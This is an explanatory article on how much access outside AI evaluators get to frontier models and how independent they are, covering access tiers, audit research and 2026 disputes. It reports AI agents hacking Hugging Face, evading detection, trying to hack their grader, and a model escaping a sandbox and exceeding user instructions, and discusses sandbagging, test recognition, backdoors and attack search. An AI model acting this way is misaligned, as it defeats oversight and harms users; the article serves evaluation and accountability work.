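# Depth of model access and independence of AI evaluators

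## Kinds of model access and kinds of independence

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. Usually, an evaluator gives the model questions or tasks and studies its responses. Other evaluations examine the safety procedures of the model's developer. The companies that train frontier models, the most capable of their day, run many such tests themselves, and several also let outside organisations test their models. Outsiders bring specialist knowledge, for instance of biology or hacking, and have less reason than the company to conclude that its product is safe.

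The value of an outside evaluation depends heavily on the evaluator's access and independence. Access is what the evaluator can see and do. Independence is how far the evaluator can choose, run and publish the work without the consent of the developer, the company that trains and controls the model. More access tends to mean less independence, because most of what an evaluator would like to see is on the developer's computers.

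### Who the outside evaluators are

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests models before release and reviews developers' own risk reports. Apollo Research looks mainly for deception by models. Transluce, another nonprofit, specialises in methods that look inside a model, and SecureBio assesses biological risks. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) puts it at over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, compared with roughly 21 to 50 people at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo. When these organisations work on unreleased models, they are access-dependent evaluators, because the developer can refuse or withdraw the access they need.

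Academics and hobbyists are mostly unaffiliated testers, who probe a released model through an ordinary account, have no agreement with its developer, and publish what they find.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a system of private auditors with deep access to developers. Its authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work and access if developers adopted the proposal. These organisations therefore have an interest in the paper's claim that current access is inadequate. That interest does not affect the paper's definitions, which are useful whatever one thinks of the proposal.

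### Four levels of access to a model

With black-box access, an evaluator can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. This is enough to show that a danger exists, for example when a tester gets the model to write working attack code. Failing to get such code is much weaker evidence that the model can't write it, because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the things a user might type.

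Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model gives to words. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then drawing one. Suppose that a model, asked some yes-or-no question, would give a dangerous "yes" one time in a thousand. A black-box tester who asks a hundred times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. An evaluator who can read the probabilities sees the figure of 0.001 after asking once. (The numbers are only an illustration, and the gain is less tidy for long answers.)

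White-box access lets an evaluator examine a model's architecture, its weights (the numbers learned in training), and its activations (the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer). The evaluator can use the activations to train a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict some property from those values. Evaluators can use probes to look for signs of sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on a test.

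Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, such as training data, code, logs, internal test results and staff. An evaluator with logs and decision records can check whether the developer ran the tests it claims to have run before a release, which the evaluator could not do by questioning the model.

In Brundage and colleagues' scheme, grey-box access includes black-box access, and white-box access includes both. Outside-the-box access is separate from all three. An evaluator might interview staff and read internal reports without access to the weights. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, which gives them white-box access, but they may know next to nothing about how the developer trained it.

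The borders between the levels are less settled than the names suggest. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, use the same three colours for model access and sort several items differently:

- They count custom fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on examples the evaluator supplies, as grey-box access. Brundage and colleagues put it outside the box.
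- They count helpful-only models as black-box access. These are versions that the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests, and they let an evaluator tell a model that won't answer from one that can't. Brundage and colleagues put these outside the box too.
- They count the chain of thought, the reasoning text that some models write before answering, as black-box access. For Brundage and colleagues it is grey-box.

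The disagreement seems to come from two ways of sorting access. Charnock and colleagues sort by what the evaluator does with the model, so they treat querying a helpful-only version like any other querying. Brundage and colleagues give more weight to what the developer has to provide beyond the model it sells. Their own categories are not fully consistent, since their glossary lists training data under white-box access and their table of levels lists it under outside-the-box. A statement that an evaluator "had grey-box access" therefore means little unless the reader knows which items the developer supplied.

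### Information and time

Charnock and colleagues treat access to the model as one of three dimensions. The second is information about the model, which they divide into training data, the set-up in which people will use the model, the developer's internal evaluations, and its safety measures. For each, they describe minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure. For internal evaluations, minimal disclosure means that the developer only asserts something about its results, as when OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict its own. Substantial disclosure adds the methods, sample sizes and margins of error. Comprehensive disclosure lets the evaluator read the full internal reports and the test transcripts.

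The third dimension is time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers sign voluntarily, requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators and treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues argue that in one to three weeks an evaluator can run existing tests and catch obvious problems, but usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed. This weakens elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full capabilities so that tests don't understate them.

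They then group the dimensions into three access levels. AL1 combines black-box access with mostly minimal information, and they think it might suit a minor update. AL2 combines grey-box access with more information and might suit a release with a large jump in capability. They judge that developers could clearly provide it today. AL3 combines white-box access with comprehensive information. To their knowledge, no outside evaluator had tried this on a closed model by January 2026, but they worked from public documents, so private arrangements may have gone further.

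AL1 gives evaluators considerably more than a paying customer has, including helpful-only versions, chains of thought, checkpoints (saved versions of the model from points in its training) and the full 20 business days. Some well-known evaluations had less time than that. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days for the Astra model in 2026 but got four, so it cut the scope of its assessment.

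One dimension of access can only partly make up for another. An evaluator who can read the model's output probabilities doesn't have to sample repeatedly, which saves days. But extensive internal documents are of little use to an evaluator who has no time to read them. A backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour set off by a secret trigger, is very hard to find by prompting, even for an evaluator who has the full training data.

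### The parts of independence

An evaluator's independence involves at least five separate questions, though people often treat it as a single property. An evaluator can be independent in some respects but not in others.

A developer that chooses its own evaluator can pass over an organisation known for harsh reports. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to keep companies from seeking out a favourable auditor.

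One kind of independence is financial. Evaluators rely on a mixture of philanthropy and payments from developers, and an evaluator that needs a developer's next fee has a motive to please that developer.

One kind of independence is the freedom to choose what to test and how. An evaluator who can only rerun the developer's tests by the developer's method may confirm the developer's result without learning whether the tests measured the right thing.

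An evaluator's independence depends partly on who can withdraw its access. An evaluator that hopes to test a developer's next model has a reason to soften its findings on the current one, even if the developer has never asked it to.

Control over publication depends heavily on the contract between the developer and the evaluator. A redaction right lets the developer remove specified information from a report, such as details that would help an attacker, but the evaluator can still tell the public that it found something serious. Publication approval lets the developer decide whether the report appears at all, so the evaluator may have to stay silent.

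In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) draw a related distinction between authority over an evaluation's design and authority over the resources it uses: computing power, data, funding and access to the models. They judge authority over a resource by whether a provider can withdraw it at its own discretion. A philanthropic grant therefore counts as the evaluator's own for as long as it lasts, but free credits from a provider count only in part.

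They applied this to twelve African evaluation projects and to three joint testing exercises run by an international network of government AI safety institutes. In one of the joint exercises, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom in 2025, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran any of the models. Across the African projects, evaluators who controlled the design but not the resources had at most partial independence.

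That last result is partly true by definition, since Adan and colleagues count the ability to keep an evaluation going as a component of independence. Their sample is also small and bears more on regional capacity than on audits of frontier developers. But the distinction applies to those audits too, because an evaluator with complete freedom over method still can't run a test that needs the weights if it has only black-box access.

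The table applies the five questions, together with Adan and colleagues' point about who runs the models, to four evaluators.

| Evaluator | Free on | Bound on |
|---|---|---|
| METR, testing unreleased models | Research methods; takes no payment from developers | Access to future models; free use of developers' products |
| UK AI Security Institute, testing before release | Funding, which comes from government | Access, which developers grant voluntarily |
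| Unaffiliated tester of a released model | Choice of model, questions, publication | The account, which the developer can close |
| Kenya's institute in the 2025 joint exercise | Writing of new tasks | Running of the models, which the lead institutes did |

The entry for METR follows its own disclosure, quoted by NPR, that its work with non-public models and its free use of computing power give it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with AI companies. Even the unaffiliated tester, the most independent of the four, depends on the developer, because researchers who probe a model aggressively may break its terms of use and risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats.

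### The trade-off, and the dispute of September 2026

An unaffiliated tester needs almost nobody's permission, but can test only the released model, and only after its release. The developer of a closed model has to grant each deeper kind of access, and can later refuse it. Developers also have real reasons for caution. Output probabilities can reveal parts of a model's architecture, stolen weights would give a competitor the whole product, and a list of weaknesses in the safeguards would help anyone trying to bypass them.

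People who agree that this trade-off exists still disagree about what to do. Some would accept dependence on the developer to get deeper access, because they think shallow tests miss too much. Others would put independence first, because they don't trust findings that the developer could have shaped. Still others want some evaluators to have deep access and others to stay independent, with each group checking the other's work.

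This argument reached the general public in September 2026, after a series of events that Nolan (2026) recounts in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had hacked Hugging Face, a repository for open-source AI. Researchers later found that OpenAI had kept quiet about an earlier episode in which agents took over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and shared tips there on evading detection. In the second week of September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Several of his colleagues backed him.

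In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets without being asked to and tried to hack the program that graded them. As a first step, he proposed that every frontier developer admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with ongoing, "employee-like" access. They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. He compared them to the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes place inside banks.

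Anthropic committed to this step immediately, regardless of what other companies did. Nolan reported that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied on X that he liked the idea and that OpenAI would adopt it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. NPR described his position more loosely, as interest in such an arrangement.

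This was a large offer of access compared with earlier practice. In January, Brundage and colleagues knew of no pilot in which a developer had given outsiders more than testing through an interface, chains of thought, helpful-only versions, some documents, private attestations and a single staff interview. The offer also suited the incidents, because testers who wait for a public release cannot see what agents do inside a company during training or internal tests. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's claim that embedded evaluators could check a company's actual practices "at the level of nuts and bolts".

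The offer made evaluators only partly independent. They could publish freely, but the developer chose them, and Anthropic's first choice, the consulting firm Accenture, already had other business with the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators and that only legal mandates would change this. In the document they signed at the White House at the end of September, six AI companies also promised to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, but this too was voluntary.

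By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed them among five principles for legislation. Such a law could stop a developer from refusing evaluators altogether, but it would still have to specify who chooses them and who pays.

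## The case that rigorous evaluation needs deep access

A law could force developers to admit evaluators without settling how much the evaluators could see. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued that rigorous audits need more than black-box access, which lets auditors only send a model inputs and read its outputs. As far as was publicly known at the time, outside auditors of the leading models had worked with black-box access and a few documents. Most of the 21 authors were academics, but three worked at Apollo Research, which would gain from deeper access.

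### Five limits of black-box audits

Casper and colleagues name five limits:

1. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, so they easily miss failures that only strange inputs set off, such as backdoors.
2. Auditors can't study the parts of a system separately. A commercial chatbot is usually a model plus filters, and an auditor who gets a refusal may not know which part produced it. Anthropic met the reverse problem when it tested OpenAI's models through a developer interface, and warned that many of its findings would not carry over to ChatGPT, which can add instructions and filters.
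3. Results can mislead. A system may pass statistical tests for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the outputs on those cases and leave the flaw in place.
4. Explanations are unreliable. Auditors can vary an input and watch the decision change, but this often points to the wrong cause. Asking a language model for its reasons doesn't help much, because the reasons it gives often don't match how it reached the answer.
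5. Auditors learn little about how to fix what they find. The developer can train the model on the failed examples, but this may leave the underlying problem untouched.

### What deeper access adds

An auditor who has a model's weights can search for failures more efficiently. The auditor computes a gradient, which shows how each small change to an input would raise or lower the chance of a given output, and follows it towards inputs that make the model fail. A black-box tester has to try an input, look at the result and guess again. Gradients work best on images, because pixels can change by tiny amounts. Language models require approximations because words can't be adjusted this way, but the method still finds strings of apparent gibberish that no human tester would think to type.

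This advantage is smaller for language models than the paper's title suggests. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that prompts written by people are among the most effective attacks. They also note that researchers found several of the best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on an open-weight model and then trying them on the closed models.

An auditor with white-box access can also disturb the model's activations directly. A backdoor might need an exact trigger phrase that nobody will guess, but disturbing the activations may provoke the hidden behaviour without it. Staying safe under such disturbance is better evidence about a model's worst behaviour than handling a list of prompts well. The supporting results in 2024 came from image models.

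Casper and colleagues illustrate the value of reading internal representations with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model answers differently when users say they are conservative or liberal. A black-box auditor can collect many answers and see no difference, but other questions might have revealed one. A white-box auditor can train a probe to predict a user's stated politics from the model's activations. If the probe fails, the model probably isn't carrying the information it would need to pander, though a better probe might succeed. If the probe succeeds, as it probably would with a capable model, the auditor still doesn't know whether the model uses the information.

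The authors also concede that nobody could yet explain in detail how a leading model works. The tools vary widely in quality. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), an automated investigator found 83–91% of hidden behaviours with a new tool for altering activations, 42–44% with no such tool, and 35–39% with an older one.

Fine-tuning can reveal capabilities that prompting misses. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but this often leaves the underlying knowledge in place. If a small amount of further training brings a dangerous ability back, the model probably had it already. Others could then recover it the same way if the weights leaked or the developer sold fine-tuning as a service. An ability that appears only after long training on specialist material is harder to interpret, because the training may have taught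 it.

Helpful-only versions and checkpoints serve a similar purpose. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), which reports the model's tests, Anthropic compared successive checkpoints on about 200 tasks to look for signs of sandbagging. An earlier checkpoint did clearly better than a later one on eight tasks, five of which concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. On three of those five, the later checkpoints were refusing, and the helpful-only version scored highly. Anthropic could not fully explain the drop on the other two, and warned that subtle sandbagging "could easily go undetected" by such a check.

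Tests of this kind require infrastructure as well as permission. OpenAI had outsiders review one set of worst-case experiments rather than run them, on the grounds that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure.

Outside-the-box access lets an auditor trace a behaviour to its cause. Researchers who searched widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. They could hardly have established this by prompting a model. An auditor who knows that a developer's human raters came from a narrow group can look for that group's biases. Internal reports show how the developer reacted to bad results. Apollo Research wants outsiders to assess whole training runs, including checkpoints, training tasks, reward signals and the developer's response to warning signs. It argues that testing the final checkpoint won't be enough to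 detect scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Apollo plans to carry out such assessments itself.

Auditors may also need help from the developer's engineers. After METR audited an Anthropic model, Anthropic concluded that it could have helped METR find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about METR's approach. Casper and colleagues cite this as a reason for developers to give auditors technical assistance, but accept that an audit loses its independence if the developer can influence it at will.

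They call deep access "necessary but not sufficient" for rigour, and think developers can grant it without handing over the model. Auditors could run white-box tools through an interface that never releases the weights, or work on site, as international inspectors do at nuclear facilities.

### Models that recognise tests

Since 2024, outputs have become harder to interpret because models often recognise when they are being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models transcripts of tests and of real use, and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

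Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, and a model that can may not behave differently in one. Much of the evidence on behaviour comes from experiments with activations. For its system card on Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic used a tool that turns activations into short verbal descriptions. In simulated audits, it found signs of test recognition in 7.6% of the model's turns, and in most of those the model had written nothing about a test. Another 9.4% of turns were unclear. Signs of test recognition appeared in roughly 0.3% of about 2,700 turns from coding work inside Anthropic.

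Anthropic then took an early version of the model and suppressed the internal signals linked to recognition. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mostly through more cooperation with misuse. Random changes of the same strength had smaller effects. The altered model still misbehaved less often than unaltered Claude Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic had found a similar effect in Opus 4.6 and offered two interpretations. The model may behave better because it thinks it is in a test, in which case the tests understate how readily it would assist real misuse. Or suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises a malicious request, in which case the same suspicion would protect against misuse equally well in real use. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* studies a model whose deployment behaviour was known, because the researchers had trained it to write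 code one way in tests and another way in deployment. When they suppressed its recognition of tests, it used its deployment style even in tests.

Other studies found little or no effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one that found a compliance gap above 1% in only five of 25 models, and another in which models' remarks about being tested had limited effect on their behavior. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), suppressing test recognition didn't raise self-preservation scores in either of the two models checked. The researchers could not run the check on Claude Haiku 4.5, a closed model, or DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight one.

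Despite these mixed results, a black-box evaluator can't tell from good behaviour alone whether a particular model is one of those affected. Apollo Research declined to give any formal assessment of Opus 4.6, according to its *Scheming research*. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes what appears to be the same case, in which the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. Anthropic withheld full results for Haiku 4.5 on three families of tests for a similar reason, according to a passage that Willison quotes. In May 2026, Apollo Research called for deeper, white-box access on these grounds.

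Black-box testers can use Li and colleagues' method to measure how recognisable a test is, and then try to make the test more realistic. The UK AI Security Institute has worked on more realistic tests, but found that models, when asked, could still reliably tell its alignment tests from ordinary use.

### Use inside the company before release

Tests of a released model come too late for some risks. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that developers will use their most advanced systems internally first, and that this use appears to be ungoverned. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that internal systems can be configured differently from public ones, have more privileges and do higher-stakes work. Someone who tests the public version may therefore be testing a different system from the one used internally.

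Models have already done harmful things before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* recounts several cases from Anthropic's system card. An early version of Mythos escaped a restricted environment and described how on public websites. The model also posted internal code publicly against a user's wishes, and in another case shut down more jobs than the user had asked it to. Outsiders know about these cases because Anthropic reported them. To discover such conduct themselves, evaluators would need logs, internal versions and conversations with staff more than the weights.

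### O'Neil's reply

Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician whose company audits algorithms, answered Casper and colleagues on her blog, mathbabe, in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). She wrote that all five of their points were wrong, but she accepted three as true and denied only that they were flaws in black-box auditing.

She rejected the claim that black-box auditors must guess which inputs matter. Her company uses all the historical data it can get, whether clients provide it or regulators demand it, so it sees how a system treated actual people. As for misleading results, she argued that an auditor doesn't need to care about a system's reasoning as long as the system consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests.

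O'Neil agreed that black-box auditors can't examine a system's components, but said that an audit should establish whether something is going wrong. If a health algorithm treats Black patients badly, she argued, the auditor should show that, and whoever repairs the algorithm should find the faulty part. She also agreed that audits offer little help with repairs, but thought this was healthy because auditors paid for repairs would have a reason to find problems, or to find only those they could fix. She accepted that black-box explanations are unreliable, but thought that explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense and that auditors should test for harm instead.

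Most of this is convincing for the systems she audits. An algorithm that ranks patients or job applicants makes the same kind of decision thousands of times, so good records will usually show whether it treats one group worse. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) makes the related point that outside researchers and users often see behaviour that controlled tests may miss. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) suggests that more data or computing power may make important audits possible even when companies resist giving model access.

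However, O'Neil's audits go beyond strict black-box access because they use a company's records of past decisions, which are outside-the-box information. Her argument shows that an auditor may not need to look inside the model, but her method still depends on the company consenting to share its records or a regulator requiring it to.

Historical data also can't show a harm that hasn't happened yet. O'Neil told a commenter that every system needs constant monitoring because things change in weird ways. Monitoring is a sensible response to discrimination, since a company can detect it, stop it and compensate the people harmed, but it is a poor response to a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, because evaluators would want to know about that risk before anyone tried.

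### "Did", "cannot" and "would not"

O'Neil and Casper et al. largely defend different kinds of claims. O'Neil wants to establish that a system did something, such as treating a group of patients unfairly, whereas developers and regulators of frontier models often want to know that a system cannot or would not do something.

One authentic transcript is enough to prove that a system did something, even if the tester can't explain why and the system never does it again in later tests. But a count of failures found this way is only a minimum, as *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out for legal AI tools, because some failures don't show in the output.

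A system's outputs can't prove that it lacks a capability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out the most a model can do. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) describes the usual view that a claim that a system can't do something is "only as good as the effort spent asking". *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) explains that evaluators typically support such a claim by breaking a dangerous act into the capabilities it requires, designing tasks for each one, and estimating from the results whether the model has them. The argument fails if they overlook another route to the same act, if the tasks measure the wrong thing, or if the model performs below its ability.

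Deeper access mostly helps with the last of these problems, but doesn't solve it. A helpful-only version removes refusals, fine-tuning can bring out dormant abilities, and probes may reveal sandbagging. Anthropic, which has every kind of access to its own models, tested whether Opus 4.6 could plan rare harmful actions that would escape detection, but brought out so little of the model's ability that it lost confidence in the results. Barnett and Thiergart note that the gap between what evaluators elicit and what a model can do matters less for misuse, where evaluators need only find what human users could elicit. A misaligned model acting on its own might use abilities that no evaluator had discovered.

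A claim that a system would not do X concerns situations that nobody has tested. Clean tests, meaning those that find no misbehavior, are strong evidence against a harm that would be frequent if present. A run of 1,000 clean, independent tests is about 23,000 times as likely if a model never misbehaves as it is if the model misbehaves in one conversation in 100. If the alternative is one conversation in a million, the run is only about 1.001 times as likely, so the evaluator learns almost nothing. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated where clean tests stop being informative and applied the result to eight sets of tests. They were adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

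Such calculations also assume that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. If it recognises the tests and behaves better in them, running more of the same tests won't correct the error. An evaluator with white-box access can look for signs of this recognition and try to suppress it, but may miss some forms of it.

In a passage about Opus 4.6 that METR (2026) quotes in its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, Anthropic said that simulations, interpretability work, monitoring and external tests had found no evidence of dangerous misaligned goals, and that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from that assessment. Anthropic's confidence about how the model would behave therefore depends partly on a claim about what it cannot do, which is the kind of claim that evaluators find hardest to establish.

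## The case that access granted by developers compromises findings

An evaluator with full access to a model can still produce a misleading report if the developer influenced who did the work, what they examined or what they published. People who put independence first think this danger makes deep access granted by a developer less valuable than it seems.

Much of the evidence for this case comes from outside AI. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared 13 systems for auditing and inspecting things such as company accounts, nursing homes and children's toys, and reviewed research on what makes audits accurate. They class ten of the systems as third-party, meaning that an ostensibly independent body does the checking. In six of those ten, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. If the company also decides the scope of the audit and what the auditor can see,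 and little happens after the audit, they think the result "may be functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit", in which a company audits itself.

Raji and colleagues call the lack of access the most significant vulnerability of AI auditing, and observe that the established systems all give auditors some confidential information. They don't claim that independence matters more than access. But they briefly mention, and leave to future research, the possibility that access only matters when the auditor is also independent. The independence-first view relies on this possibility. If it is true, giving a dependent evaluator more access would make its report longer but no more reliable.

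A developer can influence findings by choosing the evaluator, narrowing the questions, refusing to invite the evaluator back, withholding the report, or paying for the work, and each method would leave different evidence.

### Choosing the evaluator

A developer that can choose a lenient evaluator does not need to pressure a strict one. Raji and colleagues cite research finding that car owners who can choose their inspector tend to choose a lenient one, and are less likely to return to emissions-testing stations that fail cars. Researchers have found similar patterns in credit ratings, supply-chain audits and accounting. This can happen without any inspector lying, because strict inspectors lose customers.

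If AI developers behave like car owners, evaluators with a record of harsh reports should get fewer invitations than equally skilled evaluators with a milder record. Evaluators chosen by a developer should also find fewer problems than those chosen by someone else. The second comparison is hard to make for unreleased models because developers have granted access voluntarily and so have helped decide who tests them.

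There is better evidence that developers can control who evaluates their models than that they abuse this power. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would assess its internal models and safety measures: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which builds tools for interpreting models. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the assessment teams. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) OpenAI could use this power to exclude people who might leak secrets, or people who might find embarrassing problems. An outsider who saw only the final list couldn't tell which kind of people it had excluded.

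### Narrowing the questions

An honest and competent evaluator can still give false comfort if the developer steers it towards the parts of a system that work well. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned an audit from ORCAA, Cathy O'Neil's company. O'Neil has defended black-box auditing against Casper and colleagues. According to Raji and colleagues, the audit covered the documentation of just one of HireVue's assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models. Pymetrics, another hiring-software company, helped frame the questions for its own audit, an arrangement the auditors called "cooperative".

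Restrictions on information can have the same effect. A researcher found that audits by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers had missed several major violations, and attributed this partly to managers screening the documents and interviews beforehand. Advance notice can also help the audited party. Patients at 205 English hospitals reported cleaner conditions during inspection periods.

This kind of influence would likely produce reports that are accurate about what they cover but leave out the areas where serious problems later emerge. The staff who speak to evaluators would also likely be more positive about the company than a random sample of their colleagues.

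OpenAI's arrangements with its four assessors could compromise their findings. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo Research can speak to, and that Transluce can work only with models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. PricewaterhouseCoopers' auditors worked under similar limits and missed major violations. A company might have good reasons for these limits, such as protecting trade secrets. If an evaluator published a list of everything it asked for but couldn't get, readers could at least judge whether the gaps looked harmless.

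### Refusing to invite the evaluator back

If hoping to test a developer's next model leads evaluators to soften their reports, those reports should be mildest when a decision about future access is near, especially from evaluators with few other developers to work with. Evaluators that publish damaging findings should also be more likely to face delays, narrower terms or refusal when they next request access.

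The closest evidence from other industries concerns familiarity. Across nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, monitors were more lenient towards businesses they had inspected before. Credit-rating teams were less accurate when they dealt directly with clients. These auditors may have feared losing a customer, or they may have come to like the people they were auditing. Guaranteeing evaluators future access would help with the first problem but not the second. Regulators sometimes address the second by requiring auditors to rotate, but the evidence on rotation is mixed. One study of accounting firms found few benefits from changing the lead partner, although companies corrected more of their past accounts in the two years after a change.

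Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, questions METR's independence from Anthropic on two grounds. Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there, and METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as having a conflict of interest. That is a good reason to doubt that METR would meet an accountant's standard of independence, but it doesn't show that METR has softened any particular finding.

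Unaffiliated testers face less of this pressure, but they still face some. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers studying how it delivers adverts. In March 2024, more than 200 AI researchers signed a letter asking AI companies to protect responsible testers from account bans and legal action, according to ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks*.

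### Holding back the report

A developer that controls publication can distort what the public knows even when every evaluator is candid. Suppose ten evaluators test a model and three find a serious problem. If the developer lets only the other seven publish, each of their reports may be accurate, but someone who reads them all will wrongly conclude that nobody found a serious problem.

If developers were suppressing bad results, some evaluations would go unpublished, reports of bad results would take longer to appear, and redactions would mostly cover damaging conclusions rather than technical secrets. But outsiders can only notice a missing report if they know the evaluation took place. Raji and colleagues therefore propose a registry of audit reports, with summaries available either to everyone or to vetted people.

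In the HireVue case, the company communicated the results to the public and made people sign a nondisclosure agreement before they could read them. Anthropic and OpenAI have also sought significant control over what evaluators publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, though both companies disputed parts of that account.

### Paying the evaluator

The evidence that it matters who pays an auditor is unusually strong, because it includes a randomised trial. For two years, researchers compared environmental auditors paid by the firms they audited with auditors paid from a common pool of government money. Those paid from the pool were more accurate.

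Selling other services to the audited company also seems to be a problem. Enron paid Arthur Andersen for consulting as well as auditing, and many people partly blame this for accounts that overstated Enron's profits by $1.5 billion. Other researchers found that financial auditors did worse work when clients seemed willing to buy more services from them later. Emissions-testing stations with more to sell were more likely to pass cars that failed to meet the standard. But a study of expert reports on takeover targets found no effect on the reports' quality.

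If the same holds in AI, an evaluator that has other business with a company should judge it more leniently than one that doesn't. Anthropic may have created a chance to test this by starting with Accenture, which had other business with it and is supplying staff from Faculty, its specialist AI arm. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Anthropic is paying Accenture directly because it considers the work important and urgent. Anthropic also said that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, which is roughly what the trial supports. Readers will be able to compare Accenture's findings with those of METR, which is also assessing Anthropic, though differences in skill and access will make this harder.

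METR takes no payment from AI companies. It is funded mainly by donations from foundations, individuals and pooled funds, and has a small technical contract with the European AI Office. It didn't charge OpenAI for its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Developers give it free use of their models, including for its own research and engineering. It now refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. In an earlier fundraising post, however, METR's Beth Barnes wrote that it was open to such gifts if they didn't come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding.

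In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with the $13.6 million in contributions that CNBC reported for all of 2024. The new commitments make it easier for METR to turn down developers' fees and compete with AI companies for staff. But METR still can't buy access to an unreleased model from a developer that doesn't want to give it.

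Apollo Research says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market rate, as clients do in more established industries. It refuses payment that depends on the results, and it accepts no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. It also keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. These rules prevent a developer from offering a bonus for a good verdict, but Apollo might still hope for another contract.

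Avoiding developers' money may not be enough to make an evaluator independent. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities that in turn fund evaluators, and that staff move freely between the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of the charities are linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they will do the most good. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs the evaluation organisation Guidelight. Hedley previously worked at OpenAI as a policy and ethics advisor and at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds also support METR. Bak-Coleman asks whether people would trust an environmental watchdog with similar ties to BP and Shell.

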